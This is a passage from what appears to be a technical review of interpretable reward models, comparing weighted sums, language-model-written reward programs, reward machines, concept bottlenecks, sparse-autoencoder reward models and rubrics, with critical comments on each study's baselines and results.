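Yao and colleagues also tested the penalty on human preferences between texts. They used the 2,048 outputs of a fixed language model as features and learned only the weights. The penalty improved preference accuracy by at least 3%, although it kept only 4% to 8% of the weights. It kept about 90 weights with 800 comparisons and about 150 with 3,200, as expected if more data can support a larger model.

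The smaller weighted sum predicted people's choices better than the larger one, but the experiment did not compare either with a neural network on the same features. The result isn't readable either, because the language model's outputs have no names and 90 is a lot of weights. The method would improve readability more if applied to a long list of named features, such as several hundred Python functions from a language model.

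### Adding a neural correction to a known reward

Engineers don't have to choose between a weighted sum and a network, because they can add the two together. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with a known reward and learn a correction from preferences:

total reward = known reward + correction(state, action, known reward)

The known reward stays fixed during training. Three neural networks produce the correction, and a final step keeps it between −1 and 1. Training fits the sum of the known reward and the correction to the judge's choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the networks only have to learn what the known reward gets wrong.

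Most of the tests used Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm presses buttons, opens doors and so on. The simplest known reward was a weighted sum of two features with equal weights:

known reward = −(distance from hand to object) − (distance from object to goal)

Other versions used a known reward written by a language model or learned from demonstrations. The main neural baseline was PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from preferences.

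On Meta-World, agents trained with any version of the combined reward learned significantly faster than those trained with PEBBLE, and the advantage was larger with poor feedback. When the simulated judge answered only five questions at a time instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while agents with the two-distance reward and a correction succeeded at least 85% of the time. In a button-pressing task where the judge gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, these agents succeeded in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 16.0% for another purely neural method. At an error rate of 15%, these success rates fell to 46.0% and 2.3%.

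The gains carried over to a physical robot arm. After 600,000 steps of training in simulation, agents with a combined reward picked up a block and moved it to a target in 85% of attempts, while PEBBLE's agents never succeeded. The gap was smaller on an easier pushing task, with final success rates of 95% for the combined reward and 90% for PEBBLE. In a small test with five volunteers as judges and 400 comparisons, agents with the combined reward again learned faster than PEBBLE's.

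Cao and colleagues also trained agents on known rewards without any correction. On two Meta-World tasks, these agents succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents with the correction reached 100%. This gap does not measure how much performance is lost by using a weighted sum, because they did not fit the weights of the known reward to the judge's choices. It would have been useful to also test a sum of the same two distances with learned weights.

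How much of the combined reward a person can read depends on how much the known part contributes. In DM-Control, a benchmark of simulated walking robots, the known reward was

known reward = (uprightness − 1) / 2

where uprightness is 1 for a vertical torso and −1 for an upside-down one. The combined reward learned faster than PEBBLE here too. But a robot that stands still with a vertical torso already earns the highest possible known reward, so everything about walking is in the neural correction.

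The known part can even be misleading. In one test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the known reward, so it favoured keeping the hand away from the button. The correction soon outweighed the known reward, and the agents still learned to press the button every time. A person who read only the known reward would have expected the opposite behaviour.

Since the correction lies between −1 and 1, it can change the difference between two states' rewards by at most 2. A reader can therefore be sure which state scores higher only if their known rewards differ by more than 2. This never happens in DM-Control, where the known reward ranges from −1 to 0, and in Meta-World the distances are usually too small to produce such a difference.

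A tighter limit would keep more of the reward readable. With corrections between −0.1 and 0.1, the known reward would decide every comparison in which it differs by more than 0.2. The networks would then be less able to correct a bad known reward, and Cao and colleagues did not test how much this would reduce performance.

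## Experiments with formulas and programs as rewards

There are too many possible formulas and programs to try them all. Early work searched for good ones through random variation and selection, and most recent methods use a language model to write the reward.

### Formulas found by evolution

*Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues, 2020) presents LISR, a method that evolves reward formulas using a population of agents. Some agents are neural policies that change at random. Each of the others is trained by reinforcement learning with its own formula as its reward. A formula can be at most three layers of operations deep. After every round, LISR ranks the agents by their true return, keeps the best agents' formulas, and creates new ones by altering those formulas or swapping parts between them.

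The LISR experiments used four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On three of them, a population that mixed formula-trained agents with evolved policies did substantially better than evolved policies alone. Agents that learned only from formulas did badly on all four robots, but reached the top score on two small games, PixelCopter and Catcher, without help from the evolved policies. On the Atari game Amidar, the mixed population outperformed every alternative. In simulated football, it matched a standard algorithm at scoring in an empty goal, but did worse against a defender and a goalkeeper.

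These results don't show that a formula can match a neural reward model, because LISR's neural baseline was a curiosity bonus. Such a bonus rewards an agent for reaching states that a network cannot yet predict. It encourages exploration but does not learn what the task rewards, whereas LISR evolved its formulas using the true return.

The formulas were also hard to read. One for PixelCopter uses 22 operations, compared with 5,634 parameters in the curiosity networks, but Sheikh and colleagues say they cannot claim it is interpretable. The formula takes the tangent of the cosine of the distance to the next obstacle. Another line calculates −|1 − distance|, and the next takes the largest of that value, 1 and three other quantities. Since −|1 − distance| is never above 0, it is never the largest and has no effect on the reward.

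### Programs written from demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to write the reward and to repair its mistakes. Their method learns from recordings of an expert and of random behaviour:

1. The language model reads some of the expert recordings and writes a set of Python functions that should score expert states high and other states low.
2. A fitness score measures how well each function separates the two.
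3. The language model receives the code of a promising function, along with states that it scored badly, and rewrites it. The search keeps the fittest functions and repeats this step, typically for 100 generations.
4. An agent trains on the best function. Its trajectories join the non-expert examples, where they can expose bad behaviour that the function rewards.

The fitness score is

D = exp(reward) / (exp(reward) + π)

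fitness = average of ln D over expert states + average of ln(1 − D) over other states

where π is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action taken. If π is 0.5, a function that gives 2 to an expert state and −2 to another state has a fitness of −0.3. Swapping the two rewards lowers it to −4.3.

The printed programs show errors that rewriting can correct. In BabyAI, a set of small grid rooms in which an agent follows written instructions, an early program used the same colour code for yellow and purple, which a later version fixed. Another program initially gave full reward for standing next to the target object, but after many generations it required the agent to face the object.

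### Results on simulated robots

The neural baselines on MuJoCo were GAIL and AIRL, which train a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's and use its output as the reward. The table gives average returns over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder, wrote the programs.

| Robot | True reward | Program, GPT-4o | Program, Qwen3 | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
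|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 (54) | 2,143 (80) | 2,106 (76) | 2,056 (92) | 2,028 (82) |
| Walker | 2,675 (292) | 2,072 (576) | 2,229 (600) | 1,982 (101) | 2,108 (293) |
| Ant | 6,239 (237) | 5,707 (210) | 6,085 (804) | 5,521 (674) | 4,308 (306) |
| Humanoid | 6,455 (302) | 5,809 (106) | 5,921 (301) | 6,521 (337) | 6,512 (291) |

The better of the two programs has a higher average than either network on Hopper, Walker and Ant. These leads are small compared with the variation between runs, and choosing the better program slightly biases the comparison in the programs' favor, so it is safer to treat these results as ties. On Humanoid, both networks clearly did better than the programs and about as well as the true reward.

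Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers describing the humanoid. For the MuJoCo robots, the model could write a function that summarised how each feature differed between expert and other states, which worked well when there were fewer features. A better language model might therefore close the gap, since the humanoid's reward doesn't require a network.

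This comparison is fairly even because the programs and the networks score the same kind of state, and AIRL trains its network on the same objective that the programs' fitness score measures. However, Sapora and colleagues do not say how many demonstrations they used for the programs on these robots. GAIL did much worse with 10 demonstrations than with 200, so without that number the MuJoCo results cannot support the claim that programs need less data.

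### Results in BabyAI

Sapora and colleagues report results for BabyAI, where they used 8 expert recordings per level to learn the programs and 2,000 to train GAIL. When GAIL also had only 8, its agents almost never succeeded on most levels. The table gives success rates for some of the 20 levels and for a version in which one reward covered many levels.

| Level | True reward | Program, 8 recordings | GAIL, 2,000 recordings |
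|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the door at a given location | 39% | 100% | 40% |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Sort two balls into rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Many levels, one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

Agents trained on the programs succeeded more often than agents trained with GAIL on 16 levels and equally often on four. But the programs had much easier inputs. They read each room as a grid of codes for the objects and their colours, so a program could find every red ball with one line of code. GAIL's reward model was a vision-language model with half a billion parameters that took pictures as input. A small network that read the same grid would have been a better baseline.

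The programs also benefited from the language model's earlier training. Even one demonstration was enough for some accuracy, presumably because the model had already learned much about what opening a door involves. This is a practical advantage, but it comes from that training and not from the form of the reward.

*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a language model's training data could include a benchmark's original code, which the model could then repeat from memory. To avoid this, Sapora and colleagues invented the three levels marked "new". Two of them were too hard to be informative, because agents rarely or never succeeded even with the true reward. On the third, the agent trained with the program did better than the one trained with GAIL but much worse than the one trained with the true reward.

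That third level also shows the gap between accuracy and return. On all 20 levels, the programs separated held-out expert states from other states with 100% accuracy. Yet when the agent had to match a door to a key, agents trained on the program's reward succeeded 44 percentage points less often than those trained on the true reward. The accuracy test was probably too easy, because the other states came from an untrained agent, which would rarely produce a near miss such as opening the wrong door.

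Sapora and colleagues describe similar mistakes on other levels. Some programs ignored the order in which the agent had to open two doors, and some ignored where it put the balls it was meant to sort. The researchers say that adding a recording of a mistake to the non-expert examples easily fixes it, but someone first has to anticipate the mistake or wait for an agent to make it.

### Rewriting a program to speed up learning

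On the level with two doors, one program was correct but gave the agent so little guidance that it got stuck. Sapora and colleagues then showed the language model complete expert recordings and asked it to write a program whose reward rises steadily along them. The new program trained much better agents, and faster. Such guidance probably also explains why some programs trained better agents than the true reward did, since in BabyAI the true reward is given only for success.

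Extra reward for getting closer can backfire unless it has the form that the shaping theorem requires. A person can check a readable program for this problem. One printed program gives 100 points for facing the target and 1/(1 + distance) otherwise. An agent that waits beside the target without facing it earns half a point per step, or at most 50 points in a 100-step episode, which is less than it would earn by finishing the task.

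The method's main limitation is handling camera input. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are better suited to raw pixels, and that code would be difficult to write for a task such as "navigate to the cat". *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes that most reward programs rely on information available only inside a simulator. Its own method converts video into a description of how things move, and a language model then writes a formula that uses this description.

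### Learning from one expert trajectory

Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, choose between reward programs without running an agent at all. A language model receives a description of the task and writes five programs. Each program scores one expert trajectory, a large set of recordings of mixed quality, and 10,000 copies of the expert trajectory with random noise added. The programs are then ranked by

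dominance = ½ × (share of recordings that score no higher than the expert) + ½ × (share of noisy copies that score lower than the expert)

with a small tolerance for near ties. A program that places the expert above 90% of the recordings and all the noisy copies scores 0.95. The language model then compares the best and worst programs, suggests improvements and writes five more.

Sun and colleagues tested PROF on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot behaviour. They used the chosen program to label the recordings with rewards, then trained policies on them with a standard algorithm. Scores for each dataset run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and the table gives their totals.

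| Source of reward | Nine walking and running datasets | Six maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 692.4 | 378.0 |
| PROF program | 724.8 | 409.4 |
| SEABO (distance to the nearest expert step) | 713.3 | 400.8 |
| ORIL (neural network) | 588.5 | not reported |

The program beat the neural network by 136 points over nine datasets, but 79 of those points came from a single dataset, on which the network did very badly. The network was slightly ahead on three others. SEABO, which uses no reward network, almost matched the program, so the network's low total is stronger evidence of a weakness in this particular network than of an advantage of programs.

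The program also started with more information, because the language model's instructions stated the goal and explained every number in the observations, while the network had only the recordings. Sun and colleagues took the baselines' scores from an earlier paper. They ran the program search only once per task, so the spread over five training runs does not show how much finding a good program depended on luck.

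Performance peaked after one round of rewriting on the walking and running tasks and after two on the mazes, then declined. Sun and colleagues suggest that further rounds may exploit weaknesses in the dominance score, so a program can score higher while training a worse policy.

### Programs and networks learned from preferences

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared reward programs with networks learned from preferences. GPT-4 reads a task description and the environment's code, without the true reward, and writes six reward programs. An agent trains on each program. A judge picks the best and worst of the six agents, and GPT-4 uses these choices to write six more programs. After five rounds, the judge has made the equivalent of 49 comparisons.

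The neural baselines were PEBBLE and two similar methods. The table gives the best score among the three on each of five tasks. Both the tasks and the judge were simulated. The last column gives the scores of programs that GPT-4 wrote without any feedback.

| Task | Best network, 49 comparisons | Best network, 15,000 comparisons | Programs, 49 comparisons | Programs, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
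| Ant | 5.99 | 8.54 | 12.04 | 9.35 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 9.23 | 8.31 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 13.23 | 9.48 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 25.03 | 23.88 |

GPT-4's programs did far better than the networks. Even the programs written without any comparisons outscored every network trained on 15,000. Most of the advantage on the two robot hands must therefore come from GPT-4's existing knowledge, the environment's code or the way the experiment selected its results. GPT-4 may also have seen the tasks' original rewards in training.

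The way the researchers selected results favoured the programs. They ran each search five times, training 30 agents each time, and reported the best score, so a program's score is the best of 150 agents, while a network's is the best of five. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, because both used the same language model and the same number of programs. In that comparison, feedback helped on Ant and the Shadow hand, although scores varied a lot between searches.

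Five volunteers also judged videos of agents on five tasks. Agents trained with this feedback scored higher than agents trained without it on all five, but only barely on two. On another task, making a humanoid jump like a person, 17 of 20 people preferred the agent trained with a volunteer's feedback to one trained without feedback. These results are evidence that people can steer the search. The study didn't compare the jump with one learned from a neural reward.

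To test whether the form of the reward matters, researchers would have to give the network the same advantages as the program. For example, the language model could judge thousands of pairs of trajectories, and the network could learn from those judgements before it saw the 49 comparisons. The network could also receive the quantities the program calculates, such as the distance from a fingertip to an object. Both kinds of reward should get the same number of attempts. None of these studies included such a baseline, so they show that language models can write good rewards but not that programs are more accurate than networks.

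### Tasks that require memory

Some tasks depend on what happened earlier. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent must go to a coffee machine and then to an office. Suppose two routes visit the same squares equally often, but one reaches the office before the coffee machine. Any reward that scores each position separately, whether it is a neural network or a decision tree, gives both routes the same return.

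A reward machine solves the problem by keeping track of the agent's progress:

```
stage 1: at the coffee machine -> go to stage 2
stage 2: at the office -> reward 1, task complete
```

The agent sees the current stage as well as its position, so it can learn to behave differently before and after collecting the coffee.

The experiments by Parac and colleagues described earlier, in which a vision-language model identifies what is in each image for the reward machine, included several tasks like this. When an agent had to visit six objects in a set order of colours, it succeeded 98% of the time with a reward machine and never with the best reward from a vision-language model alone. When it had to pick up a ball, a box and another ball, it succeeded 93% of the time with a reward machine and 44% without one. The agents without a reward machine had policies with memory on these tasks, so a lack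 of memory does not explain their failures.

In a separate test, Parac and colleagues asked the vision-language model to estimate progress on the task "reach a triangle, then a circle". The correlation between its estimates and the true order of events was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when objects turned yellow after the agent visited them, and to 0.99 when the researchers split each recording at the point where the agent reached the triangle. Splitting up a task that required no memory made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the reward machine helps by supplying memory. But the vision-language model received the images in shuffled order, so it had no other information about what had already happened. A neural reward model with its own memory would be a stronger baseline.

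Reward machines usually need someone to define events such as "at the office". Krug and Neider's *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces these events with conditions on the raw state, such as 2 ≤ x < 3, and learns both the conditions and the stages. The method starts with a single stage. Whenever the machine predicts the wrong reward, a solver looks for the smallest machine that fits every trajectory found to expose an error so far.

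In a grid of offices, the method learned a reward machine that gave the correct reward on every possible trajectory. When positions were continuous, the boundaries it learned were off by at most about 0.002. Agents with a reward machine did better than a neural network policy that saw the last 100 states. However, both kinds of agent received the true reward during training, so this comparison measures the benefit of memory rather than the accuracy of the reward models.

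A reward machine has a fixed number of stages, which limits what it can count. For example, it can require three deliveries, but not as many deliveries as orders if the number of orders has no limit.

### How readable the winning programs are

The programs that did well vary greatly in length. Sapora and colleagues print a program of about 30 lines for Hopper and one of about 220 lines for setting a timer on an Android phone. Most lines are easy to follow individually, but few people could keep 220 of them in mind.

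Even the short program is misleading. It refers to features only by number, and a comment describes one line as a "strong bonus" for negative values of feature 0. The line actually adds twice the negative value, which lowers the reward. With the program's other terms for this feature included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2. The program therefore penalizes the positive value slightly less, contrary to its comments. A careful reader could find the error with a little arithmetic. Each term uses only one feature, so the program is an additive model written as code.

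The timer program looks for digits in the instruction and assumes one minute if it finds none. If a user asked for "half an hour", the program would reward the agent for setting a one-minute timer. Someone reading the program could catch this fault before any agent trained on it, whereas finding such a fault in a neural reward model would require testing an instruction that triggers it.

Researchers disagree about whether rewards written by language models are interpretable. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) calls reward programs relatively interpretable and easy to modify, but warns that they can miss important parts of a task that the available variables don't describe. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) says that Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and refines reward code, lacks interpretability.

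The studies of LISR, GRACE, PROF and ICPL did not test whether people understood the rewards. ICPL's volunteers watched videos and did not read any code. The closest evidence comes from a user study by Muslimani and colleagues, in which participants tried to choose the reward functions that would train better policies. When they saw only the functions, 55% chose no better than random. Several said the functions were hard to interpret and that they had to rely on intuition.

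That study tested whether people could predict how a reward would affect training, which is harder than working out how it scores a given state. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* describes planned tests of the easier skill, such as asking which of two options a reward scores higher. Researchers could run these tests on the Hopper and timer programs, with and without the comments, and check whether readers notice the faults.

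## Tests of language-model reward models on human-labelled text

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated judges. The exceptions were small tests, such as the reward trees learned from 62 people's preferences. Reward models for language models learn from much larger collections of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the better one. Language models supply many of these labels, although people often call them human preferences.

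| Dataset | Who supplied the preference labels |
|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit users, by voting on replies |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Members of the public comparing chatbots |
| UltraFeedback | A language model, GPT-4 |
| Preference-700K | A mixture of people and language models |
| Skywork-80K | A mixture of people and language models |

Only SHP and LMArena, whose data *Feedback Forensics* (2025) describes as crowd-sourced, consist entirely of people's choices. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), a reward model trained only on that paper's dataset, which a language model labelled, agreed with the labels in four sets of human preferences 66.8% of the time on average. People's own inconsistency explains part of the shortfall, but a reward model that matches a language model's labels will not necessarily match people's.

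### What the readable part contains

An ordinary reward model for text already ends in a weighted sum. A language model reads the prompt and answer and turns them into a few thousand numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. The score is

reward = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Nobody can interpret this sum because the h's have no named meanings. Interpretable designs keep the language model and the sum, but add features that people can name between the two.

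If such a model is as accurate as an ordinary one, a network can base its reward on named features without losing accuracy. This wouldn't show that the network is unnecessary, as a 20-leaf tree with the same accuracy would, because the network still scores how honest or clear an answer is. These designs are only partly interpretable for that reason, like the image rewards built on vision-language models.

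The last step in computing a reward model's score is a sum, which splits the score exactly into contributions from the language model's internal components. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared these contributions with the effect of swapping each component's activity between the better and the worse answer. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another, so the components with the largest contributions were not the ones that mattered most.

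### Named qualities

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues introduced the second of those models, ArmoRM, in 2024. It scores an answer on 19 rated qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and a small network sets their weights for each prompt. The later image-and-text model weights its 21 named qualities in much the same way.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for overlapping definitions, uneven labelling across datasets and not testing the individual quality scores. Their own model has a concept bottleneck: the reward can depend on the answer only through ten named concepts. A small network scores these concepts from the output of a language model, LLaMA-2 7B. The concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability.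 As in ArmoRM, the concepts' weights depend on the prompt.

The experiment used UltraFeedback's prompts and answers but replaced the preference labels. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better on each of ten concepts, and a weighted sum of those judgements became the new label. The test therefore cannot measure a loss of accuracy, because the right weighted sum of the concepts reproduces every preference. The experiment also didn't include a model without the bottleneck. A fair comparison would need such a model and preference labels collected independently of the concepts.

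The study does test a way to reduce the number of labels needed. UltraFeedback has 63,967 prompts, so labelling ten concepts for one pair of answers per prompt would take about 640,000 judgements. Laguna and colleagues instead collected labels in batches of 320, choosing those with the highest expected information gain. Suppose two equally plausible versions of the model give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that answer A is the more honest. Their average, 0.5, has one bit of uncertainty, while each version alone has about 0.47 bits. A label would therefore provide about 0.53 bits of information about which version is right. If both versions gave 0.5, a label would provide none.

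This method improved concept accuracy faster than random selection did, while preference accuracy stayed about the same. The lack of improvement in preference accuracy is slightly worrying because it could mean that the ten scores carry information about preferences that has little to do with their names. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that concept bottlenecks can leak information in this way. They checked the concept scores against held-out labels, but GPT-4o produced those labels, so the check does not show that people would use the names in the same way.

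### SARM

Researchers don't need to label concepts in advance if they can find features and name them afterwards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a reward model called SARM. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a list of numbers as a much longer list with few non-zero entries, from which it can reconstruct the original. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable idea.

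1. Zhang and colleagues ran about a billion tokens of web text through a Llama 3 language model and recorded its activity halfway through, at the end of each sentence.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these recordings. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.
3. They discarded the second half of the language model and attached a weighted sum to the features.
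4. They trained the weights and the remaining half of the language model on Skywork-80K, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The autoencoder stayed fixed.
5. GPT-4o named the features after reading passages that activated them.

The table uses three of SARM's real weights with invented activations.

| Feature, as named by GPT-4o | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | 0.000801 | 200 | 0.160 |
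| Ethical considerations | 0.000706 | 100 | 0.071 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 | 50 | −0.041 |

These add up to about 0.19. A real score can have 192 such rows, so tracing it is possible but tedious, and nobody could survey all 65,536 weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on RewardBench 2, which covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills. Many of the benchmark's labels mark the correct answer rather than the one a person preferred.

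| Reward model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, from the 8-billion model | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| SARM with a random encoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (ordinary) | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |
| SARM, from a 3-billion model | 2.0 billion | 62.5 |

The comparison includes no ordinary reward model of SARM's size. The closest match is Skywork-Llama-8B, which was trained on the same preference data but kept all its layers. SARM's 1.8-point lead comes mostly from one of the six categories, Ties, which tests questions with several acceptable answers. SARM did slightly worse on factual accuracy and safety. The scores therefore show no sign of an overall loss, but they don't measure the autoencoder's effect. Measuring it would require training the same half of the language model with an ordinary weighted sum and no autoencoder.

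Other results suggest that SARM's accuracy comes mostly from the opaque layers before its autoencoder. Even with a random encoder in place of the trained one, SARM scored higher than ArmoRM. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 36.2 with the autoencoder attached after layer 7 to 53.6 after layer 10 and 62.5 after layer 14. Reducing the number of active features in the readable part from 144 to 48 lowered the score by only half a point.

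The feature names are less reliable than the scores. Step 4 changes the language model after the autoencoder has learned its features, so features that each stood for one idea may no longer do so. GPT-4o named the features from the finished model, but some names fit badly. An offer to answer further questions activated the feature named "ethical considerations", and a joke about three tourists in a bar activated "derogatory and offensive". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not match the concepts people want.

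They also changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers. This shows that the feature responds mainly to good safety answers, which is useful for adjusting the reward. It is weaker evidence that the feature represents safety, because a feature that detected something else these answers share, such as a standard refusal phrase, would pass the same test.

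### Comparisons on the same data

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test than the SARM study. The researchers froze a language model already trained as a reward model, then trained different last steps for it on the same comparisons. The ordinary last step was a single weighted sum. The alternative used several weighted sums, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that set how much each expert counted based on the prompt.

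With ordinary training, the router used all the experts about equally and the experts behaved alike. Wang and colleagues therefore added penalties that made each prompt rely on only a few experts, kept every expert in use and discouraged agreement between experts. A language model then described each of these sparse experts based on the prompts that used it most. The table gives preference accuracy.

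| Data and size of language model | Ordinary | Experts, no penalties | Sparse experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-700K, 3 billion | 83.5% | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| Preference-700K, 8 billion | 82.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| SHP, 3 billion | 70.7% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| LMArena, 3 billion | 64.6% | 61.1% | 60.2% |

On Preference-700K, the sparse experts match the ordinary model. On SHP they are half a percentage point behind, or about eight of the 1,497 test comparisons. They are clearly worse only on LMArena, and most of that loss appears even without the penalties, so splitting the last step into experts seems to have caused more of it than making the experts distinct. SHP and LMArena both contain only people's choices. Two datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but the tie on Preference-700K, which has mixed labels, may not carry over to purely human ones.

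The experts are also less readable than a list of named qualities. For example, the description "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" indicates when an expert counts, but not what it rewards in an answer. A weighted sum of unnamed numbers determines that.

Wang and colleagues tested the descriptions by having a second language model judge whether prompts matched each one, then correlating its judgements with how strongly the router used the expert. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was −0.19 for an expert described as specialising in software advice, so that description was wrong or useless. Five annotators found the sparse experts' prompts significantly more coherent than those of the other expert models, but did not rate the descriptions significantly better.

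In the same comparison, SARM's features correlated at only 0.09 with their descriptions, and its preference accuracy on Preference-700K was 75.7%, almost eight points below the ordinary model's. Wang and colleagues describe learning weights for features fixed beforehand. If they also kept the language model fixed, their version lacked the training that probably accounts for much of SARM's original score.

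The gap was even larger for another method that uses sparse autoencoders. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, designed it to explain preference datasets rather than to serve as a reward. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets. In Wang and colleagues' test, however, the method was 60.4% accurate, and its gain over guessing was less than a third of the ordinary model's. Preference-700K mixes mathematics, safety and personal advice, and a feature may improve answers in one of these areas but not in another, which fixed weights cannot allow for.

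### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) train one language model to write a short rubric for each pair of answers and another to use that rubric to choose between the answers. A much larger model creates the training examples. It analyses both answers, quotes evidence for each strength or fault, and writes criteria that explain the difference. The researchers keep only rubrics that lead to the recorded preference.

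| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, trained judge (8 billion) | 92.0% | 85.8% | 83.2% | 87.0% |
| Rubrics, untrained judge (8 billion) | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Written reasoning, no rubric (8 billion) | 91.0% | 85.0% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (ordinary) | 92.5% | 70.1% | 77.0% | 79.9% |

The rubric model leads the ordinary one by seven points on average, but the two learned from different data and use different language models. BR-RM, in the third row, reasons in writing before it decides and comes within two points of the best rubric model. Most of the seven points therefore probably come from written reasoning or a newer language model rather than the rubrics. Liu and colleagues did not train a plain scalar model on the same examples, which would have helped to separate these causes.

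It is also unclear how much the judge relies on the rubric. Before building their own system, they deleted criteria from an existing rubric dataset and retrained the reward model, and accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 95.7%. They conclude that many criteria were redundant, but the judge also sees both full answers and may reach much the same decision whatever the rubric contains. A rubric can be a plausible explanation for a choice made on other grounds, whereas a model with a concept bottleneck must at least base its decision on the named scores.

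The system writes the rubric after seeing both answers, so nobody can inspect the criteria for future answers in advance. A fixed list would be easier to check. *AutoRule* (2025) extracts general rules from UltraFeedback for use as rewards, including one about correcting users' misconceptions accurately and politely. But a language model still has to decide whether an answer follows such a rule.

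### Policies trained on these rewards

Equal preference accuracy doesn't guarantee equally good policies, as the earlier discussion of reward variance explained. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy on SARM, so their claim of "superior alignment performance" is based on benchmark scores. Laguna and colleagues didn't train a policy either. Wang and colleagues used their sparse experts to train language models to be more creative or more scientifically rigorous. Adjusting the router to the desired quality before this training gave slightly better results, with win rates of 53.0% against 45.5% for creativity and 52.0% against 44.5% for rigour. But both policies in each comparison learned from sparse experts, so the test doesn't show how a policy trained on an ordinary reward would have performed.

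*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the missing comparison for a related design. The study used a sparse autoencoder to find 256 directions in a language model's activity that distinguish good answers from bad ones. One reward model received only an answer's position along these directions, while the other received all the activity. The language model being trained produced pairs of right and wrong answers, each reward model discarded the pairs it ranked the wrong way round, and the language model learned from the rest. The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, has reference answers written by people, and one of the two safety tests, SafeRLHF, contains human preferences.

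| Test | Reward accuracy, 256 directions | Reward accuracy, all activity | Policy score, 256 directions | Policy score, all activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 94.4% | 94.7% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| Adversarial prompts | 90.2% | 90.3% | 60.4% | 59.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 93.6% | 93.6% | 65.2% | 64.9% |

Here, nearly equal accuracy did lead to nearly equal policies. The researchers argue that the 256 directions are more reliable on answers the language model writes itself, but the evidence for an advantage is slight. The SafeRLHF test set has 1,000 examples, so a lead of 1.2 points is only 12 examples, and the researchers reported the best of five rounds of training. Random directions also gave reward accuracies of 88% to 93%, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on finding meaningful directions.

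However, this reward model isn't interpretable, because even its last step passes the 256 values through a neural network with 512 hidden units instead of adding them up. The experiment shows that a reward can use far fewer features without training a worse policy, but it doesn't show whether a weighted sum of those features would work as well.
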